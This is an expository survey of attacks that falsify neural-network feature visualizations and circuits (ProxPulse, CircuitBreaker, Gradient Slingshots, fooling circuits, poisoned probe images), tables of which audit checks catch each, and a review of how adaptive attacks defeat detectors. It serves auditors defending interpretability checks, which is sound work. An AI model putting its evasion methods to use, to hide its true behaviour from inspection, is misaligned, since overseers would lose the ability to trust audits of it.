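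Pruning also brought back the original picture. When the researchers kept only 30 percent of the network for unit 37 and repeated the visualization, the effect of ProxPulse almost disappeared. The effect weakened similarly for a unit in the fourth layer. An auditor could therefore visualize a unit before and after pruning and look for large changes.

Pruning might also remove silent units and the fooling circuit's donut gate automatically. Because both are inactive on photographs, their weights have a gradient of zero and should be among the first removed. Nanfack and colleagues did not test this.

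A change after pruning isn't proof of manipulation. In *SPADE*, Soltani Moakhar, Iofinova and colleagues (2023) pruned networks separately for individual photographs, partly to get clearer visualizations of units with several meanings. In one example, a network had mistaken a matchstick and a spotlight for a lighter. Nobody had falsified the lighter unit's visualization, but pruning for the matchstick photograph produced a visualization with a match head, and pruning for the spotlight photograph produced one with a flame.

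These changes can be helpful. In a study by Soltani Moakhar and colleagues, people correctly identified the part of an image that had influenced the network in 69.8 percent of cases with pruning and 56.7 percent without it. But an auditor would need to know how much pruning normally changes a visualization, particularly when it removes 70 percent of the network. Nanfack and colleagues found that a unit's behaviour on photographs is preserved best when more than half of the network remains, so keeping only 30 percent, as was done to restore unit 37's picture, may also alter ordinary units.

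### An attack on the circuit

The results against ProxPulse may be strong only because it wasn't designed to change circuits. Nanfack and colleagues therefore developed a second fine-tuning attack, CircuitBreaker, which changes the channels that appear in a unit's circuit while leaving the unit's own visualization roughly the same. They tried it separately on ten units in each of AlexNet's third, fourth and fifth layers.

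The attack barely changed the network's accuracy, and pruning preserved the units' responses to photographs about as well as before. But in the layers leading up to the attacked units, the new ranking of filters was only weakly correlated with the original. In the 2026 journal version, Nanfack and colleagues summarize the change as a fall from near-perfect correlation to about 0.6. If this is Kendall's tau, which the earlier version used, about 80 percent of pairs of filters kept their order. However, a diagram shows only a few top channels, so even a moderate change in the ranking can replace most of what an auditor sees.

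The pictures within the circuits also changed, although the evidence is harder to interpret. The researchers report a similarity ratio mostly below 1 for the earlier channels and close to 1 for the attacked units. By their definition, the ratio should never fall below 1, so they probably printed it inverted. Their diagrams do show different channels and pictures in the earlier layers.

One attacked unit in the fifth layer appeared to detect round objects with a vertical axis. As expected, its original circuit contained channels for curves and for vertical lines. After the attack, the circuit contained mostly different channels, but Nanfack and colleagues judged it plausible too. An auditor who saw only the new circuit would have had no obvious reason to doubt it.

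Attacking many circuits at once was harder. When the researchers targeted 30 units in the fourth layer together, accuracy fell by about 0.7 percentage points and the rankings changed less than in the separate attacks. They show two circuits from this test, one of which had barely changed. An auditor who traces many circuits therefore has a better chance of finding some that are intact, but may struggle to tell which without the original network.

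CircuitBreaker kept each attacked unit's visualization recognizable, whereas ProxPulse replaced the visualization and left most of the circuit in place. To defeat a check that compares a unit's visualization with its circuit, a supplier would have to give the unit both a false visualization and a circuit that appears to explain it. Nanfack and colleagues did not attempt that combination, so they did not test whether pruning would still restore the original visualization.

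## Mapping the known fooling methods against the checks

No single check exposes every attack described so far, so an auditor has to combine several. To choose them, the auditor needs to know what each attack changes and which checks have been tried on it. Two research groups have published comparisons of the attacks, but they disagree about ProxPulse, and both leave some attacks out.

### The two published comparisons

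In the 2024 version of the paper that introduced ProxPulse, Nanfack and colleagues tabulate whether each attack can change a unit's synthetic visualization, its top-activating images or its circuit. According to their table, Gradient Slingshots and the methods of Geirhos and colleagues can change only the synthetic visualization, and the attack that moved goldfish up the rankings can change only the top-activating images. They list ProxPulse as able to change both, and CircuitBreaker as able to change all three.

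A cross in this table means only that nobody has demonstrated the effect. Four of the five rows have a cross for circuits, but only ProxPulse's comes from an experiment, because nobody had previously studied how these attacks affect circuits. The three ticks for CircuitBreaker overstate the evidence. CircuitBreaker aims to leave the attacked unit's own visualization unchanged, and none of the four measures used to judge its success concerns top-activating images. The ticks may be there only because CircuitBreaker builds on ProxPulse.

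Bareeva and colleagues sort the attacks differently in an appendix to the Gradient Slingshots paper. They mainly divide them into attacks that add parts to a network and attacks that retrain its weights. They consider retraining more practical because it is harder to spot, but they expect a fooling circuit to reproduce a chosen picture more exactly. They also ask what each attack preserves. ProxPulse is meant to keep the network's outputs the same but not its internal activity, so they suspect it may change what a unit detects as well as what its visualization shows. The appendix doesn't cover circuits or CircuitBreaker.

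The clearest disagreement is over whether ProxPulse can falsify a synthetic visualization. Bareeva and colleagues tried it on the wolf spider unit and scored how well the resulting pictures matched written descriptions. With one setting, the match with a wolf spider fell from 0.29 to 0.24, but the match with a Dalmatian rose only from 0.23 to 0.24, so ProxPulse had spoiled the true picture without producing the false one. With the other setting, the match with a wolf spider rose slightly, to 0.31.

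The first result would count as a success by Nanfack and colleagues' looser standard. The unit kept its function under both settings, so this test doesn't support the suspicion that ProxPulse changes what a unit detects, although the reversed rankings in some hidden layers do support it.

### Attacks that leave the network alone

Both comparisons omit attacks on the images that an auditor uses. These include the corrupted probe datasets of Srivastava and colleagues and an older attack that Brown and Kvinge (2021) describe in *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification*. They believe it was the first attack on feature visualization.

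They targeted faceted feature visualization, a variant for units that respond to several unrelated things. The auditor supplies a few dozen example images of a concept, such as stripes, along with images that don't show it. A simple classifier learns to tell the two groups apart from the network's activations, which gives a direction in those activations that represents stripes. The search then looks for an image that activates the unit and also fits this direction, so the auditor sees the unit's response to stripes separately from its other responses.

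Brown and Kvinge changed the example images by at most eight brightness steps out of 255 per pixel and left the network untouched. They then visualized every channel in four layers of Inception-V1 and measured how far apart the sets of pictures were. Two sets made with different genuine examples of stripes were 0.26 apart. The set made with altered examples was 1.34 and 1.39 away from those two sets, about five times as far.

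The attacker didn't need the network under audit to prepare such images. Example images altered using Inception-V1 also misled TCAV, which measures how much a concept matters to a network's decisions, on a MobileNetV2 and a vision transformer. Stripes no longer appeared to matter for recognizing zebras. Someone who supplies only the example images could therefore mislead an auditor.

### Four questions about each attack

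For each known attack, the table below lists what the attacker alters, which difference between natural and synthetic images the attack exploits, which explanation changes, and what stays nearly the same.

| Attack | What the attacker alters | Difference it exploits | Explanation that changes | What stays nearly the same |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fooling circuit | Architecture | Appearance | Synthetic visualization | Predictions, the unit's function, activity in the original units |
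| Silent units | Architecture | Activation strength | Synthetic visualization | Predictions, the unit's function, other activity on photographs |
| Gradient Slingshots | Weights | Starting region of the search | Synthetic visualization | Accuracy, the unit's function and, by design, other activity in its layer |
| Changed rankings (the goldfish attack and its variants) | Weights | None | Top-activating images | Accuracy, much of the order further down the ranking |
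| ProxPulse | Weights | None | Synthetic visualization and top-activating images | Accuracy; the unit's function in some layers only |
| CircuitBreaker | Weights | None | Circuit | Accuracy, the unit's own visualization and function |
| Corrupted probe dataset | Probe images | None | Top-activating images and written labels | The whole network |
| Altered concept images | Example images | None | Faceted synthetic visualization | The whole network |

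Only three of the eight attacks depend on a difference between natural and synthetic images, and each depends on a different one. Making synthetic images more like natural ones, for example by starting the search from a photograph, could weaken those three attacks but has no obvious effect on the other five.

The last column is less certain than the others because researchers measured different things. *SoK*, Noppel and Wressnegger's systematic review of attacks on explanations, distinguishes a manipulated network that is about as accurate as the original from one that gives the same answers. Suppose a network is right on 76 of 100 photographs. After manipulation, it gets ten of those wrong but gets nine of the others right. Its accuracy drops only one point, to 75 percent, but at least 19 of its answers have changed.

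Geirhos and colleagues counted how many of the network's answers stayed the same after the manipulation, and found that nearly all did. The studies of fine-tuning attacks mainly report accuracy, which could stay the same even if many answers changed. Bareeva and colleagues acknowledge that the effect of Gradient Slingshots on the rest of the network's internal activity needs a fuller analysis.

### What each check does against each attack

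The next table shows how the eight attacks fare against six checks. "Caught" means the check gives the auditor a visible sign that something is wrong, and "missed" means it doesn't. "Expected from the mechanism" marks a prediction that follows from how the attack works but nobody appears to have tested. "Changed settings" includes new start images, transformations, optimizers and visualization methods.

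| Attack | Architecture comparison | New random seeds | Changed settings | Comparison with top-activating images | Path similarity | Pruning and circuits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fooling circuit | Expected from the mechanism: caught | Expected from the mechanism: missed | Tested and missed | Expected from the mechanism: caught | Expected from the mechanism: caught | Expected from the mechanism: caught |
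| Silent units | Expected from the mechanism: caught | Expected from the mechanism: missed | Tested and missed | Expected from the mechanism: caught | Unknown | Expected from the mechanism: caught |
| Gradient Slingshots | Expected from the mechanism: missed | Tested and missed | Tested and missed | Tested and caught | Unknown | Unknown |
| Changed rankings | Expected from the mechanism: missed | Expected from the mechanism: missed | Expected from the mechanism: missed | Expected from the mechanism: caught | Unknown | Unknown |
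| ProxPulse | Expected from the mechanism: missed | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Tested and caught |
| CircuitBreaker | Expected from the mechanism: missed | Expected from the mechanism: missed | Expected from the mechanism: missed | Expected from the mechanism: missed | Unknown | Tested and missed |
| Corrupted probe dataset | Expected from the mechanism: missed | Expected from the mechanism: missed | Expected from the mechanism: missed | Expected from the mechanism: caught | Unknown | Unknown |
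| Altered concept images | Expected from the mechanism: missed | Expected from the mechanism: missed | Expected from the mechanism: caught | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

Researchers have tested only seven of the 48 combinations, and the check caught the attack in two of them. Another 26 cells are predictions, and the remaining 15 are unknown. Nobody appears to have tried an architecture comparison or the path-similarity check on a network with manipulated visualizations.

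The attack designers ran all seven tests themselves, knowing which unit they had altered and what its true visualization looked like. An auditor searching an unfamiliar network without that knowledge would probably do worse. They reported no false positive rate for any of the tests.

Some of the tested cells rest on weaker evidence than their labels suggest. For the fooling circuit, the test of changed settings measured whether its classifier still recognized synthetic images, but not what the finished pictures looked like. For Gradient Slingshots, the label applies only to the published version. Random transformations exposed an earlier version in one small network. The two successes are also narrow, covering two units for Gradient Slingshots and one network for ProxPulse.

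Many of the predicted misses occur because the attacker has changed only the photographs, so the synthetic visualization is still true and every rerun reproduces it. Altered concept images are an exception because the auditor can repeat the search without them. The comparison with photographs should catch most changed rankings, but probably not the fairwashing variant.

CircuitBreaker is the only attack that no check in the table catches or is expected to catch, but it misleads only auditors who trace a unit's circuit.

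If the predictions are right, an auditor who compared the architecture and then looked at independently collected photographs would catch the fooling circuit, silent units, Gradient Slingshots, most changed rankings and corrupted probe datasets. Pruning would also catch ProxPulse. The most useful missing test is probably pruning on Gradient Slingshots, because only the photographs are known to expose that method. A second check would help most for units in the middle of a network, where photographs are harder to judge. It is unclear whether pruning would work, because retraining spreads its changes over weights that the network also uses for photographs. Bareeva and colleagues have published their code, so another group could run the test.

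### Wider classifications of attacks on explanations

Most research on misleading explanations concerns methods that show which parts of a single input led to a decision, rather than feature visualization. *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence* (Baniecki and Biecek, 2023) surveys more than 50 papers and defines ten common types of attack. It lists 25 works that attack or exploit explanations. Five of these concern explanations of a model's overall behaviour, and only the one by Brown and Kvinge concerns feature visualization. The survey omits the first papers by Geirhos and colleagues and by Nanfack and colleagues, which appeared as preprints the same year.

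Noppel and Wressnegger cover only explanations of single inputs, not pictures of units. Much of their scheme still applies if we replace "the prediction" with "the unit's behaviour". They call an attack targeted if it is designed to produce a particular false explanation, such as the Mona Lisa or the Dalmatian. An untargeted attack only has to change the explanation, like the one that removes a unit's usual photographs from the top of its ranking. In a semi-targeted attack, the false explanation depends on the true one, as with the fooling circuit that gave each class the picture of the class 100 places away.

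Other categories in the two classifications have no published counterpart for unit visualizations. One is the explanation-preserving attack, which changes a decision but keeps its explanation. *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Explanation for Time Series Classifiers via Dual-Target Attacks* (2026) altered inputs so that a classifier gave a chosen wrong answer while its explanation still fitted the original answer. The equivalent for a unit would be to make a penguin detector respond to rifles while its visualization still showed a penguin.

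An auditor with only the finished network couldn't tell such a unit from one that had always detected rifles and had received a false picture. The difference would matter to someone comparing successive versions of a network, who would see the same picture before and after an update and conclude that the unit had not changed. This case also falls outside the definition of manipulation used here.

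Attacks with a secret trigger have no close counterpart in feature visualization either. *Backdooring Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) describes networks in which a pattern in the input switches the explanation to a false one and sometimes changes the prediction too. Baniecki and Biecek describe a network that gives false explanations unless the input contains a certain pattern. A supplier could want the same for feature visualizations, so that its engineers could put the pattern in the start image and see the true pictures while auditors saw false ones. The fooling circuit is the closest known method, but it reacts to any synthetic image rather than to a secret pattern.

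Attackers could also poison the training data so that ordinary training produces a network with misleading explanations. Noppel and Wressnegger consider this largely an open question, even for explanations of single inputs. In their work on units, Srivastava and colleagues altered images only after training, when an auditor uses them to label the units. If altering the training data alone could produce a false visualization, whoever supplied the data might be responsible, and the company that trained the network might not know.

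The strongest attacker in Noppel and Wressnegger's scheme controls the whole system, including the software that produces the explanations. For example, a company can make decisions with a biased model and show explanations from a fairer one. A supplier with its own visualization tool could return pictures from another network. Geirhos and colleagues rule this out by assuming the auditor's method is fixed. In practice, the auditor would have to run independent software on the delivered weights and confirm that those weights are in use.

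### Sparse autoencoders and vision-language models

The table leaves out recent attacks on newer kinds of explanation because they change the explanation of one input, not the picture of a unit. *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders* (Li, Srinivas and colleagues, 2025) shows that replacing or adding a single token (a word or part of a word) in a language model's input often changed which sparse-autoencoder directions became active, although the model's own activity changed little. In one example, replacing one token doubled the overlap between the directions active for two unrelated texts.

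A tester could use such texts to corrupt a probe dataset and see whether a direction's top-activating texts change. That would be the closest equivalent to Srivastava and colleagues' experiment, but Li and colleagues' framework measures changes in which directions are active for individual texts.

*Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations* (Babadi and Karimipour, 2026) attacks the heatmaps that show which parts of a photograph CLIP associates with a description. In one example, small changes to a photograph of a bench moved the highlighted area towards the ground, while CLIP still recognized a bench. On ImageNet photographs, the overlap between the most strongly highlighted areas before and after the attack was 0.45 to 0.55, where 1 means identical areas. The attack would not affect an auditor who visualized a unit in CLIP without using the altered photographs.

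Researchers make feature visualizations of sparse-autoencoder directions, as in *SALVE*, but nobody appears to have published an attack on them. *Gradient Slingshots* comes close because it changed the picture of a direction in CLIP, but Bareeva and colleagues calculated that direction themselves from photographs of assault rifles. In the audit they imagine, the auditor might find directions with a sparse autoencoder trained after delivery, and these might not match the one the supplier targeted. It is unknown whether the false penguin would still appear for a slightly different direction.

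### Combinations nobody has tried

An attack can alter the architecture, the weights or the images. It can exploit one of three differences or none, and it can target one of three kinds of explanation. This gives 36 combinations, and the known attacks cover eight of them. Some of the others make no sense. For example, altering a probe dataset can't exploit the starting region of a search that never uses the dataset. But others look feasible, and when a combination has no known attack, it is usually only because nobody has published an attempt.

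Geirhos and colleagues' second lemma allows a fooling circuit to be hidden in ordinary layers, but nobody appears to have built one. A supplier could also use several known attacks on the same unit.

The four questions are incomplete too, because they are based on known attacks. The two published comparisons cover changes to the architecture and the weights but not to the images, although Brown and Kvinge had already shown that changing the images was enough. The table also doesn't cover manipulated visualization software.

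Each attack known in 2023 also seemed to leave an auditor with one reliable kind of image. Geirhos and colleagues falsified synthetic visualizations and Nanfack and colleagues falsified top-activating images, but each attack left the other kind largely intact. ProxPulse, an attack published in 2024, changed both kinds.

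## Why detectors built for known attacks miss new ones

Geirhos and colleagues write in their paper's list of limitations that people can easily develop a way to detect a fooling method once they know about it. But they predict that, because the number of possible fooling methods is vast, a detector for one method would probably lead to a revised attack, then to a revised detector, and so on.

They did not test this prediction but based it on the history of adversarial examples, which are images with small, often invisible changes that make a classifier give a wrong answer. Researchers have proposed many detectors for such images, and others have evaded most of the ones they examined closely.

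### Evidence from feature visualizations

A fooling circuit is probably easy to detect because it changes the network's architecture. Fine-tuning attacks such as Gradient Slingshots are harder to detect.

The claim that the number of fooling methods is vast has some mathematical support. Geirhos and colleagues consider someone who knows which images activate a unit most and least, and how strongly, and uses a rule to predict its activation for other images. They prove that for any such rule, there is a function with the same two images and activations on which the rule's worst error is at least as large as it would be if the person always guessed the midpoint between the two activations. This leaves a lot of room for manipulation, but it doesn't show that a supplier could build all those functions into an accurate network.

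CircuitBreaker is the only clear case of researchers revising an attack to get around a check. Nanfack and colleagues designed it after circuit tracing had exposed ProxPulse. Because the same group did both the attacking and the checking, the case shows that a revised attack was possible but not that suppliers would make the effort.

Geirhos and colleagues also describe a revision they did not build. If a silent unit's threshold were at the 95th percentile of the photographs' activations, the unit would also respond to the photographs in the top few percent. The top-activating images would then no longer show what the unit usually responds to, and a comparison with them could fail. The unit's behaviour on those photographs would change too, which is a drawback for a supplier trying to evade the check.

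### What a detector learns

A manipulated unit has a feature visualization that doesn't match its behaviour. Most detectors measure another property that happened to accompany this mismatch in the examples their designers had.

For example, a detector trained on networks whose silent units all produce the same picture could get a perfect score just by measuring how similar the pictures in a layer are. It would miss a network in which the supplier had altered only one unit.

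A supplier can evade a detector by removing the trace it looks for, or by requiring the attack to preserve whatever the detector measures. If a detector checks for lower accuracy or for changes in other units' pictures, the supplier can measure those too and deliver the version of the network that looks most normal.

The trace a detector relies on can even come from the test data. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, examined a detector that looked for statistical oddities in the pixels of handwritten digits. It worked against attacks that were not designed to evade it. They found that it worked because the border pixels in this collection are almost always exactly zero, and the attacks had made them slightly brighter. An attacker who knew this could leave the border unchanged. On small colour photographs, they found no detectable difference between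 natural and attacked images.

### The record on adversarial examples

Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors, including the digit detector, and evaded all of them. Six were much less effective than their designers believed, even against a strong general attack not designed to evade detectors. Against attacks designed for each detector, five added no protection, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets.

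An adaptive attack is one designed with knowledge of the detector. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines the term strictly, requiring the attacker to build the attack after the defence is completely specified, using any knowledge of the defence that the threat model allows.

Almost no proposed defences came with an adaptive test in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues report these figures in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), where they also examine thirteen defences from leading conferences, several of them detectors. They got around all thirteen at least partly, although nearly all had already been through some adaptive testing. A common mistake in that earlier testing was to reuse an attack that had beaten another defence without adapting it to the new one.

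The table shows test results for five systems. Carlini and Wagner tested the two that read inner layers or randomly switch off parts of the classifier, and Tramèr and colleagues tested the other three.

| Detector | Result in an easier test | Result against a better-designed attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A second network that reads the classifier's inner layers | Detected 99% of attacks | Evaded completely |
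| A classifier that randomly switches off some of its parts | Detected 96% of attacks | Fooled 98% of the time |
| A test of how random noise changes the classifier's output | Detected 71.4% of attacks | Detected none |
| One detector per class, alongside an ordinary classifier | 30% accuracy under attack | 11% accuracy under attack |
| One detector per class, with no other classifier | 55% accuracy under attack | 37% accuracy under attack |

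The systems with one detector per class came closest to resisting attack. Tramèr and colleagues had expected them to succeed because their designers seemed to have done everything right, including building their own adaptive attack. Fixing a flaw in that attack lowered the systems' accuracy considerably, but Tramèr and colleagues think a further large drop is unlikely.

A failed adaptive attack is weak evidence that a detector works. When Carlini and Wagner first attacked the classifier that randomly switches off parts of itself, it still detected 60 percent of their images. They worked out why the attack had failed and redesigned it, and the new version nearly always succeeded. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that nobody can automate such tests, because each attack must be carefully tailored to one defence.

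The problem remains unsolved. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes a "persistent cycle" in which adaptive attacks break new defences, and lists seven of nine defences from a 2018 conference among those broken. Some defences survive, but they scale badly to large models or guarantee protection only against changes smaller than those an attacker could make unnoticed.

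All these results concern altered images, whereas an auditor has to detect an altered network. A supplier can change millions of weights, which allows far more freedom than changing each pixel by a few brightness steps. But each attempt may require another round of training, and the network has to stay accurate. It's unclear which of these differences matters more.

### Recent detectors that claim to generalize

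*FeatureLens* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes each image by 51 numbers, such as the amount of fine grain and the direction of edges, and trains a small classifier on them. Trained on one kind of attack and tested on another, the classifier was 86.17 to 99.6 percent accurate. This is better evidence that it can detect new attacks than a test on the training attack would be. But the paper reports no attack designed to keep the 51 numbers normal.

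They also offer a proof that attacks shift these numbers measurably. It doesn't rule out an adaptive attack, because the inequality only establishes that the total shift is at least as large as the shift in two of the numbers, and the shift in those two could be zero. Another theorem shows that a classifier can separate an attacked image from the original, but it assumes that the shift is large enough.

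The second recent detector adds random noise to medical images. An attack depends on small, carefully placed changes, so noise tends to disrupt it and move the classifier's answer back towards the correct one. The answer for a clean image changes less. *Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks* (Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska, 2026) tested this on chest X-rays, brain scans and retinal photographs. On average, the detector caught 94.8 percent of successful attacks and wrongly flagged 3.0 percent of clean images.

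The best noise strength was 0.01 for one of the four known attacks used and between 0.02 and 0.05 for the other three, depending on the network and the kind of image. A hospital that didn't know which attack to expect could not choose the best setting.

Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska list "the inability to craft an adaptive attack" among their method's strengths, but they report no attempt to craft one. They argue that an attack that resists noise would be difficult to create. Tramèr and colleagues had created such an attack six years earlier against the noise test in the table above, which relied on the same idea. The new detector differs in its details and might do better, but an adaptive test is needed to show whether it does.

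### Disguised unfairness

Some traces are harder to remove because the deception itself produces them. *Washing The Unwashable* (Shamsabadi, Yaghini and colleagues, 2022) examines the case where a company makes decisions with a complex model and gives an auditor a simpler model that supposedly explains them. A dishonest company can choose a simple model that looks fairer than the real one.

They measure unfairness by the gap between two groups in the share of people who get a positive decision, such as a loan. Let G be the real model's gap. Let t be the share of its positive decisions that the simple model also makes positive, and f the share of its negative decisions that the simple model wrongly makes positive. If t and f are the same for both groups, the simple model understates the gap by

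G(1 + f − t)

Suppose the real gap is 20 percentage points, t is 0.9 and f is 0.1. The simple model then understates the gap by 20 × 0.2 = 4 points, showing 16, although nobody has cheated. The understatement disappears only if the real model is fair or the simple model copies it perfectly. An auditor therefore can't treat every understatement as dishonest, just as a mismatch between a unit's picture and its photographs doesn't prove manipulation.

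Shamsabadi and colleagues propose a detector that compares t and f between the groups. A simple model that hides a large gap has to make different mistakes for different groups, so the difference grows as the company hides more. The auditor flags the model if the difference exceeds a threshold.

In a further test, the detector faced a company that knew how it worked. On data about criminal defendants, one real model had an unfairness gap of 21.4 points. With a threshold of 0.2, the company could present an accurate simple model with no gap and still pass. With a threshold of 0.1, the fairest model that passed had a gap of 10.7 points, so the company could hide only half of the unfairness. A lower threshold would let the company hide less, but it would probably also flag more models that hide nothing.

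This is a better result than most detectors of adversarial examples achieved. An attacker can leave border pixels alone without weakening the attack, but this company had to give up part of its deception to avoid detection. For feature visualizations, comparison with photographs comes closest to forcing that tradeoff, because a false picture has to differ from what the unit responds to. But an attack such as ProxPulse may defeat it by also changing which photographs activate the unit most.

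### Advantages of the auditor

The history of adversarial examples may be too pessimistic a guide, because an auditor can choose the checks after the supplier has delivered the network. Someone who attacks a classifier, by contrast, can study its detector before choosing an image. Geirhos and colleagues accept that an auditor could probably get around a fixed manipulation with an updated visualization method. The auditor can also keep the weights and test them again years later with checks invented since delivery.

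This advantage shrinks when the supplier submits a new version after learning how the last one failed. The auditor also doesn't know which check would expose a particular manipulation, and running dozens of checks will produce some odd results even in an unmanipulated network.

Keeping the checks secret might help, but hiding only their details probably won't. Carlini and Wagner gave an attacker half of a dataset to train a copy of one detector, while the defender trained the real one on the other half. Attacks on the copy also fooled the real detector 98 percent of the time, and the changes to the images were only 4 percent larger than those used against an unprotected classifier. A supplier could similarly test a manipulated network on public visualization software.

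Fresh randomness in every test worked better. Attacks on the classifier that randomly switches off some of its parts had to change small colour photographs about five times as much, although people still couldn't see the changes. But randomness only helps if it affects something the attack depends on, and starting the visualization from new random points did not stop Gradient Slingshots. A supplier would probably find it harder to prepare for an unknown kind of check than for unknown settings of a known one, though nobody has tested this on feature visualizations.

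The defender's most promising advantage may be combining checks that are hard to pass together. To pass them all, a supplier might need one network with a false visualization, photographs that match it, a plausible circuit, a standard architecture and normal accuracy. No published attack achieves all of this.

Adding checks doesn't always make a detector stronger, however. The noise-based detector that Tramèr and colleagues broke came in two versions, one with a single source of noise and one with ten. The single-source version detected an early form of their attack 17 percent of the time, and the ten-source version only 10 percent. Ten tests give a clean image more chances to fail, so each test must be more lenient to keep the overall false positive rate the same. They also evaded a detector that combined a noise test with a measure of how easily an image could be pushed into another class,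 even though the second test would have stopped an earlier attack on the first.

In *SHLIME*, Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues (2025) combined LIME and SHAP, two popular methods that score how much each piece of information about a person contributed to a decision. Multiplying the two methods' scores resisted attacks better than using either method alone, but those attacks targeted LIME or SHAP separately. Chauhan and colleagues acknowledge that a fair comparison would need an attack designed for the combination, which they did not build.

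### How to test a detector

A good test of a detector for manipulated visualizations would hold back whole families of attacks from training, so that the test networks contain only kinds of manipulation the detector hasn't seen. For example, researchers could train the detector on networks manipulated by adding parts and test it on networks manipulated by fine-tuning. ProxPulse and CircuitBreaker belong in the same family because one builds on the other.

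Even a new family of attacks may be easy to detect if the attackers didn't know about the detector. Independent researchers should therefore receive the complete detector and enough time to design an attack on it. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* compares a final adaptive attack to evaluating a model on test data. If the detector's designers change it afterwards, the researchers need another chance to adapt their attack.

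Averaging detection rates across attacks can also make a detector look more reliable than it is. If two attacks each evade a detector on a different 50 of 100 units, the average detection rate is 50 percent, but a supplier who tried both attacks on every unit could evade the detector every time. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* suggests scoring each image by the attack that works best on it, and the same method would suit units.

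Researchers should also report how often the detector flags clean units. Carlini and Wagner recommend giving at least the detection rate at a false positive rate of 1 percent. Accuracy alone can hide a high false positive rate. Across different attacks, the lowest accuracy Yang and colleagues report is 86.17 percent, on a test with equal numbers of clean and attacked images. That accuracy is consistent with a false positive rate anywhere from zero to about 28 percent.

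A test of a detector for manipulated visualizations should use clean units from several networks, including some whose visualizations are unusual but accurate. No such detector appears to have been tested this way.

### False alarms when manipulation is rare

Even a detector with good scores can be hard to use if very few units are manipulated. Suppose that a network has 10,000 units, of which 5 are manipulated. A detector catches 95 percent of manipulated units and wrongly flags 2 percent of the others. On average, it will flag

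0.95 × 5 = 4.75 manipulated units

0.02 × 9,995 = 199.9 unmanipulated units

The auditor gets about 5 true alarms and 200 false ones, so a flagged unit has only a 2.3 percent chance of being manipulated. At the rates Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska report for medical images, the auditor would get about 300 false alarms.

A lower false positive rate helps much more than a higher detection rate. Catching all 5 manipulated units instead of 95 percent of them would raise the chance only to 2.4 percent. In the table, the detection rate stays at 95 percent and the false positive rate varies.

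| False positive rate | True alarms | False alarms | Chance that a flagged unit is manipulated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | 4.75 | 200 | 2.3% |
| 1% | 4.75 | 100 | 4.5% |
| 0.1% | 4.75 | 10 | 32% |
| 0.01% | 4.75 | 1 | 83% |

Measuring such low rates takes many clean units. If a detector flags none of 3,000 independent clean units, researchers can be about 95 percent confident that its false positive rate is below 0.1 percent. If it flags none of 100, they can be equally confident only that the rate is below about 3 percent.

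The auditor could instead put the flagged units through a second, slower check. If the second check had the same error rates as the first and its mistakes were unrelated, about 4.5 manipulated units and 4 clean ones would remain flagged. But the mistakes are probably related, because both checks could easily flag a clean unit that responds to both cats and cars.

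## Preventing manipulation before the visualization is made

When few units are manipulated, even a good detector produces mostly false alarms. A regulator or customer who can set conditions before delivery may therefore prefer to make manipulation harder. They could require a type of network whose visualizations reveal more about its behaviour, or check where the weights came from and how the supplier computed the visualizations.

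### What a peak reveals about the rest of a function

The case for constraining the network comes from theorems by Geirhos and colleagues. The theorems concern a viewer who knows only which images activate a unit most and least, and how strongly. For any other image, the viewer can guess the midpoint between those two activations. If activations range from 0 to 1, this guess is off by at most 0.5.

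Theorem 1 states that no other rule is guaranteed to do better. The proof uses two functions of a single number x between 0 and 1, which stands for an image with one pixel. Both functions have a minimum of 0 at x = 0.2 and a maximum of 1 at x = 0.8.

| x | 0 | 0.2 | 0.35 | 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.8 | 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First function | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Second function | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

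At x = 0.5, the first function gives 0 and the second gives 1. The viewer has the same information about both, so any rule must make the same prediction for both. A prediction of 0.5 is off by 0.5 for each function, and any other prediction is further off for one of the two. Theorem 2 shows that the viewer also can't tell whether the activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

Both functions have plateaus, which weakens the example slightly. The first function is at its maximum from 0.8 to 1 and the second from 0.5 to 1, so the visualization method returns 0.8 for both only if it picks that point on each plateau. A method that always picked the leftmost maximum would return 0.8 and 0.5, and the viewer could tell the functions apart. The minimums have the same problem.

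Tilting the plateaus slightly gives each function a single minimum and a single maximum. Two functions can then both have their minimum at x = 0.2 and their maximum at x = 0.8, but return 0.01 and 0.99 at x = 0.5. Even the best prediction at x = 0.5 could be off by 0.49, so the conclusion hardly changes.

The two original functions are monotonic (they never decrease) and made of straight pieces. A large enough neural network can reproduce any such function exactly, so the theorem also covers neural networks. It even covers networks that fit their training data as well as possible, although the data in the proof can be chosen to suit the function.

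### Functions that a picture can pin down

There are a few exceptions. One value determines a constant function, and two points determine an affine function of one number, because its graph is a straight line.

With two pixels, even affine functions can be ambiguous. Suppose that pixels p and q run from 0 to 1, and consider these two units:

0.9p − 0.1q + 0.1

0.1p − 0.9q + 0.9

Both have their minimum of 0 at (0, 1) and their maximum of 1 at (1, 0), so their visualizations are identical. But the first depends almost entirely on p and the second on q. At (1, 1), the first gives 0.9 and the second 0.1.

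The most useful exception is a function with a small, known Lipschitz constant. This constant, L, limits how fast the output can change:

|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ L × (distance between x and y)

Both functions in the one-pixel example have a slope of about 3.3 where they rise, so a viewer who knows that L is 2 can rule them both out. A unit that is 0 at x = 0.2 and 1 at x = 0.8 must then be between 0.4 and 0.6 at x = 0.5, because its value can change by at most 0.6 over a distance of 0.3. A guess of 0.5 is therefore off by at most 0.1 at that point, and a suitable rule is off by at most 0.2 at any x.

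This works only if the constant is very small. The constant can't be lower than the average slope between the minimum and the maximum, which is about 1.7 here. Once it reaches twice that slope, the viewer's guarantee is no better than the one from guessing the midpoint.

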